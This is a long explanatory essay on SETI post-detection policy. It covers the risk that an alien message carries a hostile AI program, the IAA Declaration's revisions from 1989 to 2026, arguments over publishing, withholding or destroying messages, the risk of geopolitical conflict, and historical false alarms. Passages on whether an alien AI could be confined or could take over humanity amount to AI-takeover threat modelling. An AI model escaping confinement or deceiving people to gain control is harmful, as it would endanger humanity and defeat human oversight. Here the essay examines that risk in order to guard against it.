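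Barnett was about 99% confident that at least one of the reassuring arguments makes the risk minimal. If none of them does, he thought there was perhaps a 10 to 20% chance that SETI would directly cause human extinction within the next thousand years. Multiplying the remaining 1% by 10 to 20% gives an overall risk of 0.1 to 0.2%. He called the estimate "highly non-robust". The 1% is a judgement about whether whole lines of argument are mistaken, and there are no data to show whether 5% or 0.01% would be more accurate. Turchin's draft estimated the probability of such an attack at around 1%, without a calculation. His published paper gives no overall figure and says that the risk "may be regarded as minor", though the harm could be extinction.

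### When running the program might be the better gamble

Christiano has suggested that people might sometimes be right to run an alien AI. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* restates his reasoning. Suppose humanity is about to build an AI that will destroy it. If the aliens' AI is hostile, people are doomed either way, but if the aliens managed to build a friendly one, it might save them. Christiano also argues from fairness that someone who did not know which of the two civilizations they would belong to might prefer that the successful civilization's AI take over rather than let the other civilization's AI destroy everyone.

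In Turchin's numerical version, humanity has a 1% chance of surviving without the program, and the program has a 50% chance of saving it and a 50% chance of killing it. Running the program then makes survival 50 times as likely. The gamble improves the odds only if the chance that the program saves humanity is greater than humanity's chance of surviving without it. If people expected to survive with 80% probability, running Turchin's program would lower their chance to 50%.

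The 50% figure is also hard to reconcile with his selection argument. Even if half of all signals came from healthy civilizations, few of those would contain an AI built to rescue strangers, whereas every infected civilization would send a program that might claim to be one. If only 1 in 200 such programs were benevolent, running one would lower a 1% chance of survival to 0.5%.

Turchin gives another reason to take the gamble seriously. A deceptive message depends on reaching many young civilizations that have not already become expanding powers. The most likely reason they have not is that most die out early. Finding such a message would therefore be a bad sign for our own prospects, which would make a desperate measure look more reasonable.

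Even then, people would not have to decide at once. They could keep a copy and run it only if a disaster were close and they had no better option. But they would disagree about how close the disaster was. With many copies in circulation, the decision could fall to whichever group was most pessimistic about humanity's chances, even if everyone else wanted to wait.

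## The Declaration of Principles from 1989 to 2026

People could settle some of these disagreements before any message arrived, and in the mid-1980s SETI researchers began writing rules for what to do if one did. Their main worry was a mistaken announcement of a discovery, not hostile programs.

### Drafting the first version

In *New SETI Protocols*, Cooper and Hanks (2025) trace the rules to a four-step code of conduct that Allan Goodman of Georgetown University proposed in 1985. The code included a public report of the discovery, international consultation, and diplomatic immunity for any visiting aliens. John Billingham of NASA, who chaired the SETI committee of the International Academy of Astronautics, called a special meeting on the subject at a congress in Brighton in 1987. Michael Michaud, a former American diplomat, then compiled the proposals into one text.

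The Academy endorsed the Declaration in April 1989. A month later, The Christian Science Monitor's *Averting 'E.T.' Fraud* described what the drafters hoped to prevent. Searches had already produced false alarms, often from radar, and some promising signals had appeared once and never again. Someone could use such a signal dishonestly to get attention, or embarrass the field through honest enthusiasm. Embarrassment would have come at a bad time, because NASA was asking for $4.5 million for the 1990 fiscal year to prepare a large search that it planned to begin in October 1992.

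The field was also small enough for an informal agreement to work. In *The Politics of Protocols*, Shuch recalls a more or less closed community, made up mainly of large government-sponsored agencies in the United States and the Soviet Union. By his account, nearly everyone who did SETI research signed.

### The nine principles of 1989

Under the first principle of the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning Activities Following the Detection of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1989), discoverers should check that extraterrestrial intelligence is the most plausible explanation for their evidence before announcing a detection. If they cannot confirm this, they may still publish the evidence as they would for any unknown phenomenon, so the principle only prevents them from attributing it to aliens too early.

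Under the second principle, discoverers should tell the other parties to the Declaration before telling the public. The other parties can then look for the signal from their own sites and form a network to watch it continuously, which a single observatory usually cannot do because the Earth turns. No party should announce the signal publicly until they have determined whether the evidence is credible. The discoverers should also inform their "relevant national authorities", so a government might hear of a possible detection before its citizens do.

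Under the third principle, once the evidence appears credible, discoverers should alert astronomers everywhere through the Central Bureau for Astronomical Telegrams, which circulates urgent news of discoveries. They should also inform the Secretary-General of the United Nations (UN) and send their data to seven international scientific, legal and technical bodies. The drafters based the report to the UN on Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty, in which states agree to share information about their space activities as far as feasible.

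The fourth principle calls for a confirmed detection to be announced promptly, openly and widely, and gives the discoverer the privilege of announcing it first. That privilege makes the second principle easier to accept, because astronomers who show an unconfirmed signal to all their rivals need some assurance that none of them will take the credit.

Under the next two principles, discoverers should share whatever data other scientists need to confirm the detection, and keep permanent records in a form that people can analyse later. If the signal stopped and never returned, those records would be the only evidence that it had existed. Cooper and Hanks point out that without them, people in the future could easily call the detection a hoax.

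Transmitters on Earth could also drown out a signal. Under the seventh principle, the discoverer should help protect its frequency by notifying the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates the use of radio frequencies. The agency could then ask its members to transmit as little as possible on that frequency, and could consider calling a special conference.

Under the eighth principle, nobody should reply before international consultation, and a separate agreement would set the procedure. Under the ninth, the Academy's SETI committee should keep the rules under review and maintain a list of willing experts, so that an international committee could form quickly after a credible detection. That committee would analyse the evidence and advise on what to tell the public.

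### The shorter version of 2010

The SETI community was no longer closed after Congress ended NASA's search in 1993 and private groups and amateurs took over much of the work. Shuch, who had led the SETI League, pointed out that its several hundred members had not personally signed the declaration. The seven million people who took part in SETI@home had not signed it either, though any of them might have discovered a signal.

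Shuch found individual clauses just as outdated. He complained that an organisation with members in over a hundred countries would not know which national authorities to tell, and that even after decades in SETI he would not have known how to reach all the bodies in the third principle. The second principle restricts only public announcements, so he was mistaken in thinking it implied that astronomers could not ask a colleague who had not signed to check a signal.

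After about five years of work, the Academy's SETI group unanimously adopted a replacement in Prague on 30 September 2010. The new version has eight shorter principles, listed in the SETI Institute's *Protocols for an ETI Signal Detection*. Its title refers to "the conduct of the search" instead of "activities following the detection", and its first principle is that researchers should search openly. *What Happens After First Contact?* (Blue Marble Space and Lau, 2026) summarises a later talk in which the anthropologist Kathryn Denning said the reason for the change was that difficulties arise throughout the research, not only after a detection.

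Much of the old procedure disappeared. Discoverers could now check a signal with any competent investigators, including those who had not signed the declaration, and no longer had to alert every party to it or tell national authorities. They had to report formally only to the public, the scientific community, the UN Secretary-General and the International Astronomical Union. They also lost the privilege of announcing first.

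The drafters added that researchers need not disclose checks in progress and should make no "premature disclosures", but they also asked researchers to answer journalists promptly and honestly. It is hard to do both if a journalist asks an observatory whether it is checking a possible alien signal, because an honest "yes" discloses the check and a refusal to comment suggests that one is under way.

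The language also became firmer. The drafters mostly used "should" for discoverers' duties in 1989, but often used "will" or "shall" in 2010. The change had limited effect because the text still applied only to signatories and nobody could enforce it. Two days after the vote in Prague, the SETI League became the first organisation to sign. Its announcement, *SETI League Embraces New International Protocols* (2010), noted that the provisions bound neither scientists nor their organisations.

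The Academy's leadership took longer. In March 2011 it replaced the group that had written the text with a committee of the same people, who reviewed their own work and recommended it again. The Academy's new president then left the decision to an incoming board. The September 2025 draft of the latest version says that the SETI committee adopted the 2010 version, but the final text says that the Academy as a whole did.

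### The revision of 2022 to 2026

In 2022 the committee set up a group to revise the text again, partly because the 2010 version predated much of today's social media and was mainly about radio searches. The group's members were Garrett, Denning, the space lawyer Leslie Tennen and the communication specialist Carol Oliver. Garrett also told Cooper and Hanks that many groups without SETI expertise had begun to discuss what should happen after a detection, and that he wanted SETI researchers to take responsibility before outsiders told them what to do.

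In spring 2025 the group asked committee members to score each principle of a draft from 1 to 10 and add comments. According to Garrett and colleagues, about 15% replied. The committee has just over 90 members, so that is about 14 people. The group used ChatGPT to help summarise their comments and wrote a new draft in August.

It then invited over 350 people to comment, including early-career researchers and about 25 experts in space law. Thirty responded, less than 9% of those invited. Of the 27 who rated the draft as a whole, at least 19 (over 70%) gave it 8 or more out of 10. When the International Academy of Astronautics announced the final version, it said the process had "involved" more than 350 researchers and practitioners, though most of them had apparently not responded to the invitation.

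Most of those who did not reply were probably indifferent rather than opposed, since people who strongly disliked the draft had good reason to respond. Indifference is still a problem, because the rules work only if people remember them and choose to follow them.

The committee voted between December 2025 and January 2026. Denning, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *A New Version of the SETI Protocols*, report a very high approval rate but give no figure. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2026), in *A new version of the SETI protocols*, record that the Academy's Board of Trustees then adopted the text. The text is dated 1 June 2026.

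Denning was scheduled to present the Declaration on 6 October 2026, in a lecture named after Billingham at the International Astronautical Congress in Antalya, Türkiye. The Academy had already ratified the text, so the congress did not need to approve it. Garrett reports that researchers presented two sets of draft guidelines to supplement the Declaration, one on communicating the science and the risks and the other on the safety of scientists. He calls the Declaration a "living instrument" and wants further guidance on signals that contain usable information.

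### What changed between 1989 and 2026

The latest version covers technosignatures of every kind, including artefacts, although the 1989 text already covered "other evidence" as well as signals. It adds explicit exclusions for extraterrestrial life in general and for unexplained objects in the Earth's atmosphere. Cooper (2026), in *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI*, reports that a few committee members, including the astronomer Avi Loeb, wanted to cover UFOs. Garrett decided to include only phenomena more than 100 kilometres above the ground.

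The committee added the call for checks with different instruments. It also dropped the Rio Scale, which rates the importance of a claimed detection and which the 2010 version had recommended for explaining candidates to the public. Under the new version, researchers should instead follow current best practice in science communication. That guidance can keep up with new research, but it gives astronomers nothing specific to use right after a possible detection.

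Researchers still do not have to disclose their checks until they have confirmed a discovery. However, the International Academy of Astronautics has dropped the 2010 warning against premature disclosure and now accepts that researchers may have to discuss unfinished work to dispel rumours. If a candidate they have already reported proves to have an ordinary explanation, they should announce that promptly. This is more realistic than the 1989 embargo. Garrett told Cooper that even small groups find it hard to keep such things quiet, and that news of the first detection of gravitational waves leaked before publication.

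After confirmation, the order of events is less clear. Discoverers should report their conclusion "promptly", but their verification report should also go through peer review, which can take months. Cooper and Hanks assume that the review comes first, but the wording also allows discoverers to announce the result at once and send the report to reviewers afterwards. The committee could remove this ambiguity with one sentence in its guidelines.

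The discoverers should again have the opportunity to make the first announcement. The Declaration also restores the long list of recipients, naming seven bodies besides the UN Secretary-General that should receive the formal report, the same number that Shuch had found unmanageable.

The list does not include national authorities as such, and the Declaration has not required discoverers to tell them since 2010. But a new principle on ethics and law says researchers should also "comply with relevant laws and regulations". So even without the old duty, the Declaration would give an astronomer no clear ground for refusing if a country's law required them to report a signal to the government or keep it secret.

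The rules on data are more specific than they were in 1989. Discoverers should publish their analysis code as well as their data, keep tamper-proof records, and store copies in at least two places far apart. Such records would help them show that nobody altered or invented the evidence.

Protection for researchers is entirely new. The Academy expects that discoverers could face harassment or have their private details published online. Institutions should therefore take steps to protect their safety and careers. Individual scientists may refuse to speak to the media, but they should do their best to ensure that their institution keeps the public informed.

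The Academy also promises a standing Post-Detection Sub-Committee with experts in science, law, ethics, social science and communication. In 1989 it planned to assemble a committee only after a detection. A task group existed by 2010, but Garrett and colleagues write of the "reconstitution" of such a body, which suggests that the earlier one had lapsed. As of June 2026, the Academy had not yet set up the new one. The sub-committee will advise governments and the public, but its advice will not be binding.

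The rule against replying before consultation remains, and it now names the UN as the main forum.

The largest change is that the Declaration is no longer an agreement that people sign. The 1989 text opens with "We, the institutions and individuals", who "agree to observe" its principles. Dropping signatures in 2026 avoids a list of signatories that would always be incomplete. However, astronomers who ignore the Declaration now break no promise of their own, and other researchers cannot look up who has agreed to follow it.

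### A voluntary text, and why researchers might follow it

Garrett told Cooper and Hanks, "We can't enforce anything". The Academy is a non-governmental organisation and cannot punish anyone. Members of its SETI committee presented the 1989 text to the UN's committee on outer space in 2000, but this did not make it law.

The space treaties do not clearly oblige a government that receives a signal from another star to tell anyone. Gertz (2016), in *Post-Detection SETI Protocols & METI*, notes that the Outer Space Treaty does not explicitly cover activities on the ground. He is writing about transmitters, but the point applies equally to telescopes that only receive signals. The later Moon Agreement obliges states to report signs of organic life and anything in outer space that could endanger people. However, Gertz reads it as applying only within the solar system, and the United States, Russia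 and China never ratified it.

The Declaration still carries some weight, partly because it has no competitor. Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2010) includes an insider's view that governments have no secret plans for a detection and that the Academy's task group is the only body preparing for one. The evidence is that Congress cancelled public funding for SETI as a waste of money. This shows that politicians were not interested, which makes secret plans unlikely but does not rule them out. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) similarly argues that no institution can yet decide such matters for humanity as a whole, though the UN comes closest.

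The main reason to expect researchers to comply is that most of the rules serve their own interests. Checking a signal before announcing it helps astronomers avoid embarrassment, and sharing their data makes other scientists more likely to believe them. They also depend on one another's good opinion, because the field is small. Gertz estimated that until about 2015 it had rarely employed more than the equivalent of twenty full-time scientists and engineers worldwide.

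These incentives are weaker when following a rule would put the discoverer at a disadvantage. An astronomer who suspects that a rival has found the same signal may not want to wait for another observatory to confirm it. Reputation within SETI also matters less to people outside the field. Garrett thinks the discoverer will probably be an astronomer looking for something else, and the Declaration is little known in the rest of astronomy. He hopes such a person would quickly find the Declaration and ask for advice before going to the newspapers.

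### Gertz's case for binding rules

Gertz, a former chairman of the SETI Institute's board, thinks this is far too much to leave to goodwill. He calls the Declaration non-binding and too general. No government had recognised it as law, and neither China's government nor its SETI scientists had pledged to follow it, although China had just built the FAST telescope. He also doubts that people would follow it in the excitement of a real detection. An enthusiastic student intern who had never heard of it could post the news online without breaking any law.

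Gertz wrote about the 2010 version, and the committee has since dealt with some of his complaints. It allows for rumours and leaks, and it plans to include lawyers and social scientists in a sub-committee where he had found mostly astronomers. Other complaints remain unresolved. The Declaration now explicitly covers artefacts, for instance, but it still has no rule about who would own an alien probe. Nobody signs the Declaration any more, so China is no longer unusual in having made no pledge, but that does not address the risk that China finds a signal and keeps it secret.

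Gertz wants national laws, new treaties, and a standing committee that reports to the UN Security Council. But a treaty without penalties can be about as hard to enforce as a voluntary declaration. In one of his own examples, China destroyed one of its satellites with a missile in 2007, which he considers a gross violation of the Outer Space Treaty, yet it faced only condemnation. Laws could also make secrecy easier. One that he suggests for the United States would let scientists announce a detection but have them send the signal's coordinates and content only to the president.

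Gertz also proposes an international congress modeled on the 1975 Asilomar conference in California, where scientists, lawyers, officials and journalists discussed the risks of combining DNA from different organisms. By his account, the guidelines they agreed on have largely governed that research ever since, though compliance was voluntary. This is the best evidence in his paper that a text like the Declaration can work. But he doubts that the success would carry over to astronomers, who, unlike medical researchers, are not used to ethics panels. If he is right, the Academy might achieve more by teaching ordinary astronomers the existing rules than by making them stricter.

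## Publish, withhold or destroy a message that may be dangerous

Astronomers who recorded a message containing a program would have to decide what to do with the recording before they knew whether the program was safe. Under the Declaration, they should publish it. Critics have suggested that they keep it secret, submit it to a review, or destroy it. These alternatives help only if nobody else can receive the message, and other people could receive many signals.

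### Why nobody can certify a complex message

The astronomer Hippke and the physicist Learned (2018) argue for destruction in *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible*. They begin with a message that people can study without a computer, such as a puzzle of 1,902,341 bits that the astronomer René Heller published in 2017. Because that number is 7 × 359 × 757, a reader can arrange the bits as seven black-and-white pictures of 359 by 757 dots and print them. The printed pictures can't act on a computer, so any harm has to come from their meaning. A short message might still cause panic, for instance by announcing that the senders will blow up the Sun tomorrow.

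A longer message could contain diagrams, equations and algorithms that nobody could reasonably print and check by hand. If the sender had compressed it, unpacking it could take billions of steps, so people would have to run the alien instructions on a computer. Hippke and Learned add that even a common program for typesetting formulas can carry out any computation, so a file that appears to contain only mathematics may contain a program. They conclude that for anything beyond plain text and simple pictures, the technical risks are "impossible to assess beforehand". They also argue that nobody could guarantee that an alien AI would stay confined forever.

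This argument is convincing for large programs but not for small ones. Nobody can certify that a program too large to understand, such as an AI, is safe. Mathematicians have proved that no single method can work out what every possible program will do, but programmers could still check a short routine for unpacking data and write their own version of it. They would then run no alien code and use the message only as data. The typesetting example is weak for a similar reason. Aliens don't know the format, so a person would have to type the formula in.

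Printing a message on paper does not remove every danger, even if the sender is not hostile. An information hazard is a risk that arises when people spread or use true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a classification of such hazards in 2011. A reader of Schneier on Security's *Malware from Space* (2018) suggested that aliens might share a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break much of the encryption that protects communication and trade before anyone had a replacement. That method might fit on a few printed pages.

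Garrett considers Bostrom's classification a more proportionate guide than a presumption against reading a message. But several of the dangers he expects come from errors rather than true information. People might misread a harmless message and act on the mistake. An AI system trained only on human languages and pictures might produce a fluent translation that reflects its training more than the signal. Publication spreads a dangerous truth to more people, but it also lets other researchers repeat the work and expose a false translation. Researchers cannot know which effect will matter more before they decode a message.

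### Whether to destroy it or read it

Hippke and Learned write that complex messages "would need to be destroyed in the risk averse case". Yet at the end of the paper they "strongly encourage" people to read an incoming message, because they believe the risk is very small and the potential benefit very large.

The two statements are logically compatible, since the first is about people more cautious than Hippke and Learned. But they do not show why anyone should be less cautious. Another reader of Schneier on Security asked what could balance even a very small chance of a terrible outcome. If extinction would be a million times as bad as the benefits of the message would be good, reading it would be worthwhile only when the chance of extinction was below about one in a million. Hippke and Learned do not estimate that chance or the ratio of harm to benefit.

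They also need to explain how they can call a risk very small if nobody can assess it. Perhaps they mean that hostile senders are probably rare, even though inspecting the code would not reveal a danger. Their advice would then depend on a guess about who sends messages. Turchin disputes that guess, arguing that dangerous programs would outnumber harmless ones.

Their choice between destroying a message and accepting the risk is also too narrow. People could study the text and pictures, examine any code without running it, and keep the rest. They would lose whatever they could get only by running the code, but they would still learn a great deal.

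Destroying a recording of the message also doesn't stop others from receiving it if the transmitter is still sending. Hippke and Learned accept that people might contain or destroy a message that arrived once, at one place, but not one that arrives repeatedly and that even amateurs may receive.

### Secrecy, jamming and delay

Turchin proposes to add four kinds of rule to the Declaration:

- The discoverers should tell only a small group of trustees exactly where the signal comes from. They should not publish its full content, give it to other institutions, or store it on a computer with an internet connection.
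- Nobody should follow instructions in a message, run a program from it or build a device that it describes.
- If a message proves dangerous, governments should ban people from downloading it again, posting it, or owning equipment that can receive it. A satellite should jam the signal.
- Researchers should postpone deliberate searches until humanity has its own superintelligent AI or understands AI better. Otherwise, they should concentrate all searches in one centre.

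The source would be hard to keep secret even before the signal was confirmed, because astronomers at other observatories need its position and frequency to check the signal. If 30 people know a secret and each has a 1% chance of revealing it in any year, the chance that it lasts ten years is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Turchin concedes that once people knew where to listen, private dishes of 1 to 3 metres might be enough to download a strong signal. Secrecy would be even harder in his own scenario, which begins with a beacon that astronomers can see from thousands of light years away, so the trustees could not hide its position.

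The main advantage of the rule against running programs is that it does not require secrecy. A laboratory can follow it whatever others do, but its restraint does not protect anyone from a less careful group with the same recording. Taken literally, the rule would also forbid running the short routines that McConnell expects honest senders to include for unpacking pictures. A better version would forbid running only those programs that people cannot check line by line.

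A weak transmitter near the Earth could jam a signal from another star, because the signal would be so faint. But covering the whole Earth would take at least three satellites, since each can reach less than half of the surface, even from the high orbit that communications satellites use. Jamming could not erase recordings that people had already made. A country with a spacecraft far from the Earth could also go on listening, and other countries might suspect that this was the real purpose of the jamming. The Academy wants the opposite of jamming, an international agreement to keep the signal's frequency clear.

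A ban on receiving equipment would be harder still. Wright, Haramia and Swiney (2022) point out in *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* that people could adapt the many dishes that now communicate with satellites, and that using them would look like ordinary radio astronomy or satellite communication. A government could not stop this without shutting down those industries.

Postponing the search avoids these problems because nobody would yet know where to listen. However, Turchin expects that even if SETI paused, astronomers could find a beacon while studying something else. He also thinks a pause is unlikely because so many enthusiastic and independent groups are searching. Alexander Panov, a Russian scientist who commented on his work, told him that a single controlled international programme would have a better chance of enforcing strict rules.

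In 2022, Matthew Barnett made a more modest proposal, to review candidate signals before anyone released them. He thought an alien message would probably be on the internet within days of its discovery. He hoped that a careful academic study of information hazards might persuade the SETI Institute to change its policy.

A review could work for a burst that only one telescope recorded and that never repeated. If a strong signal repeated, the reviewers would control only their own copy, because other observatories could record it before anyone understood its content.

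People might have time between receiving a message and understanding it. In *A Sign in Space*, an art and science project that Garrett describes, the organisers transmitted a simulated alien message for the public to decode. A community of thousands extracted the signal within days but took another year to decode the picture in it, a diagram of amino acids. If a real message took as long, reviewers could use that year to warn people about programs it might contain and to consider whether to publish decoding methods, though they could not prevent an outsider from decoding it first.

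### What the 2026 Declaration leaves open

The International Academy of Astronautics' Declaration favors openness. It asks discoverers to include "any detected information content" in their verification report and makes no exception for content that might be harmful. Garrett acknowledged to Cooper in January 2026 that the draft did not expressly address this hazard, and the final version does not either.

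It does say that discoverers should protect the evidence with tamper-proof records and "precautionary protocols", a phrase the Academy does not define but could develop. Since the phrase appears in a sentence about protecting evidence, the drafters probably meant precautions against loss and forgery rather than ways to protect people from the evidence.

The Academy could still use its planned guidelines to give the phrase a wider meaning. It could advise observatories to keep a master copy offline, to open a message only on computers without a network connection, and to run no program they do not understand. Observatories could take all of these precautions and still publish the message. Garrett told Cooper that people might be able to study a download under such a quarantine, though some risk would probably remain.

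A rule that let discoverers withhold content would conflict with the Declaration's publication requirement, unless they had to publish everything by the time of the verification report. The Academy might find a better basis for such a rule in the Declaration's principle on ethics and law. It says researchers should work with international legal authorities on frameworks for "managing the dissemination of information" about possible detections. That wording allows for a delay, but there is no agreement yet on who could order one or how long it could last.

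Garrett wants the community to consider whether confirming a signal and deciding how to handle its content should be separate decisions. For a plain tone they are the same, because it has no content to release. With a message, astronomers could announce the discovery and the signal's position at once while specialists examined the content. Garrett does not recommend a particular procedure. He thinks that openness should remain the default and that secrecy is riskier than disclosure, but he warns that nobody can take back content once people have copied it widely.

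### Whether a state could keep a signal to itself

Openness is also meant to prevent people from fighting over a message. In *On SETI, International Law, and Realpolitik*, Wisian (2020), a geophysicist and retired US Air Force major general, summarises a paper he wrote with the anthropologist John Traphagan. He argues that governments would want to monopolise contact with a more advanced civilization because its knowledge might let one country dominate the others. He supposes that about a dozen facilities worldwide could communicate over interstellar distances. American-led forces targeted far more sites than that in Iraq during the Gulf Wars, so a great power might think it could deny everyone else access. In his view, the result could be the first world war fought over information.

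Wisian and Traphagan recommended that observatories guard their perimeters, protect their staff and build links with the police. They also thought that radio telescope operators could learn from the security at nuclear plants and biological weapons laboratories. Their argument holds even if a message would not be valuable, because a government might act on the belief that it was.

Wright and colleagues reply that such a monopoly is very unlikely. A large radio telescope is expensive because it has to observe in many directions and at many frequencies. Once astronomers know where a signal is, they need only one narrow receiver and a dish that can follow one point in the sky. Wright and colleagues estimate that this equipment would cost between tens of thousands and millions of dollars. Rivals would also have plenty of time to build receivers, because a reply from the nearest star would take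 at least eight years and most stars that SETI searches are at least 200 light years away.

They also doubt that the knowledge would give one country a lasting advantage. Medieval scholars could have done nothing with a textbook on nuclear weapons. If a country were advanced enough to use an alien discovery quickly, its rivals would probably be nearly as advanced and would soon catch up.

Finally, Wright and colleagues think that the security measures could cause the conflict they are meant to prevent. If guards suddenly appeared at an observatory, other governments might conclude that it had found something. They want observatories to publish their raw data as soon as technically possible, so that any break in the routine would alert other researchers. This would make Barnett's review harder, because a pause to examine a suspicious message would reveal that someone had found one. Observatories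 could avoid this by delaying the release of all their data by the same fixed period.

The dispute depends partly on the strength of the signal, as Wisian told Cooper (2022), who spoke to both sides for *Would Global Conflict Follow First Contact?* Cooper adds that once people know where to listen, they can make up for a smaller telescope by listening for longer. That is enough to detect a tone, but to read a message they would have to combine many repetitions of it.

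China's FAST telescope uses a section of its dish about 300 metres wide at a time. A 100-metre dish collects about a ninth as much of the signal, and a 3-metre dish about a ten-thousandth. If FAST could only just read a message, the operators of a 100-metre dish with an equally good receiver would need at least nine repetitions, and an amateur with a 3-metre dish at least 10,000. If the message took a year to repeat, the amateur would need at least 10,000 years. But nine 100-metre dishes, or 625 dishes of 12 metres, could together collect enough in one year.

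The first readable message might be too faint for amateurs to read. Wright and colleagues consider it unlikely that a signal would be strong enough for large telescopes to decode but too weak for small ones, but large telescopes can search much more space. With nine times the sensitivity of a single 100-metre dish, FAST can detect the same transmitter three times as far away, and so search 27 times the volume. If transmitters were scattered evenly through space, 26 of every 27 that FAST could read would be too faint for the smaller dish.

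That would still not give one state a monopoly, because other governments could link their dishes together. It would make Turchin's secrecy more practical to maintain against the public. But it would do less to prevent the rivalry between countries that he also warns about, because governments are the most likely to have both the telescopes to receive a faint message and the computers to run a program from it.

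Wright told Cooper that he would make an exception for an "encyclopedia galactica", a one-way transmission of a civilization's knowledge. His point about slow conversations does not apply to it, since everything useful is in the first message. Garrett goes further and argues that states could compete over such a message without controlling it, because they could all receive it and still race to decode and use it first. He adds that large companies could join the race. Some already have the computing power, AI systems and networks of ground stations, and they would have no obligation to disclose what they found.

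Openness also depends on who makes the discovery. Michael Michaud, the former diplomat who compiled the first Declaration, told Cooper that Russia or China might keep a signal to itself until it had extracted the most useful information. He thought Western intelligence agencies might do the same to avoid revealing what their equipment can detect. Wright and colleagues have no good answer to this secrecy, because their routine of open data covers only observatories that take part.

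The two sides agree more about the remedy than about the danger. Wisian also wants international facilities, run by commanders from several countries, that share data with all their partners without interruption. He told Cooper that reliable sharing would be the best way to avoid having to lock down an observatory. Sharing would reduce the risk of war, but it would also give more people access to any dangerous program.

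### Signals and AI model weights

Withholding a message is worth its drawbacks only if the holder can keep it from others. An astronomer can do that with a single burst that nobody else recorded, or for a while with a signal that few telescopes can read, but not with a strong signal that repeats.

AI developers have more control than astronomers, because nobody can receive a model with a radio telescope. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its neural network. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A developer that publishes the weights has about as little control as an astronomer with a strong repeating signal, because people can copy, share and alter them, and the developer cannot take them back. People can also use the model at once, whereas the message in *A Sign in Space* took a year to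 decode.

If the developer keeps the weights on its own computers, customers send requests and receive only the answers. The developer can test the model before release, offer it to a few customers, watch how they use it and withdraw it if something goes wrong. The kind of review Barnett wanted is therefore practical for unpublished weights, even though it would fail for most strong signals.

This control lasts only until someone steals the weights or a competitor trains a model with the same ability. Wright and colleagues' point about scientific breakthroughs applies here too, since a rival that is nearly as advanced may soon catch up. A developer that is unsure what its model can do still has a good reason to wait, because it can publish the weights later but can't take them back once they are public.

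## What happened when candidate signals appeared

Nobody has yet had to decide whether to publish an alien message, but astronomers have several times detected signals they could not explain. Three cases are well documented. The first came in 1967, before there were any rules, the second in 1997, under the 1989 Declaration, and the third in 2020, under the 2010 version.

### The first pulsar, 1967 to 1968

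*The SETI Episode in the 1967 Discovery of Pulsars* (Penny, 2013) reconstructs the first case from letters, press reports and the astronomers' recollections. Martin Ryle's group at Cambridge had a new radio telescope, two hectares of wires strung between wooden poles. Antony Hewish had designed it to study quasars, which are very bright, distant sources. His graduate student Jocelyn Bell operated it and read its paper charts.

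| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| August 1967 | Bell notices some odd "scruff" on the charts, and later sees that it keeps a fixed place among the stars | Bell, then Hewish |
| 28 November | A faster recorder shows pulses about 1.3 seconds apart | People working on the telescope |
| 21 December | Hewish and Ryle discuss what to do if the source is artificial; Bell finds a second source that evening | A few senior members |
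| Early January 1968 | They drop the idea of an alien source | The same few |
| 20 February | The group announces the discovery at a seminar | Other astronomers |
| 24 February | The paper appears in *Nature* | Press and public |

The pulses looked artificial because they were short and extremely regular. They also seemed to occupy a narrow band that swept downwards in frequency, as some military radars do. The group asked nearby observatories whether they were transmitting and picked up the source with a second telescope.

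Hewish then tested whether the source was on a planet. A planet moves towards and away from us as it circles its star, so its pulses would arrive early and then late. For an orbit like the Earth's, seen edge-on, the shift could reach about 45 seconds over the roughly 25 days he spent timing the pulses. He found no sign of such a shift. Meanwhile his colleague Peter Scheuer explained why each pulse swept from high to low frequencies. Thin gas between the stars delays low frequencies more than high ones, so a burst emitted at all frequencies at once would arrive spread out in this way. Bell's second source made aliens less likely still, since two civilizations would have had to choose the same strange way of signalling. By mid-January Hewish had a natural explanation, a collapsed star only about ten kilometres across.

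Penny points out that this reasoning was not conclusive, because aliens could be common or could keep their transmitters far from any star. But he thinks the group was reasonable, since a natural explanation was available and only the sharpness and regularity of the pulses had suggested an artificial one.

Those who knew about the signal kept it secret for six months. Malcolm Longair, a member of the group with an office next to Hewish's, heard nothing until the seminar. The group normally kept quiet about any result until a journal had accepted it, so the secrecy had little to do with aliens. Hewish recalled that he and Ryle considered going to the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, if the signal proved artificial. He also recalled that Ryle, half joking, suggested burning the records, because people would want to reply and might bring on an invasion.

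Bell Burnell (then Jocelyn Bell) disputes much of this. She told Penny that the alien explanation was always a joke, and that she has no memory of Ryle proposing secrecy. The documents mostly support Penny. In a letter to the Astronomer Royal on 9 February 1968, Ryle still listed intelligent beings as one of two plausible explanations, though he thought that explanation could perhaps be discounted. In a 1971 talk, he said that perhaps astronomers should "burn our own records and forget all about it". Bell Burnell may not have been present when the senior men discussed the possibility most seriously.

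When the news came out, the group told reporters about the alien idea, and newspapers covered it extensively. Penny found little sign that it upset anyone.

### The Green Bank alarm, 1997

The second signal lasted about a day. Supercluster's *The History and Future of False Alarm SETI Signals* dates it to 24 June 1997, when the SETI Institute's Project Phoenix was observing YZ Ceti, a star 12 light years away, with a 140-foot telescope at Green Bank, West Virginia. The signal disappeared when the astronomers pointed the telescope away from the star and returned when they pointed it back. They repeated this for hours. They would normally also have checked the signal with a second antenna in Georgia, but it had broken down.

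Seth Shostak's *Aliens on Line 1*, in Air & Space, describes the wait at the Institute's California office, where some of the staff spent part of the time reading the Declaration. As the star set at Green Bank, they considered asking a telescope in Europe or Australia to take over, but did not feel sure enough of the signal. Another scientist, John Dreher, compared the signal's frequency with those of known satellites and traced it to SOHO, a solar observatory about a million miles from the Earth. The signal from SOHO's 10-watt transmitter had reached the telescope through its sidelobes, directions outside the main beam in which a dish is still slightly sensitive. SOHO happened to be positioned so that pointing the dish away from the star also lost the satellite's signal.

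According to Shostak (1997), in *Media Reaction to a SETI Success*, the press learned of the signal before the Institute had explained it. Half a day into the alarm, William Broad of The New York Times called to ask about it. Within six hours, Shostak told him that the signal probably came from a satellite. The newspaper ran no story about the false alarm.

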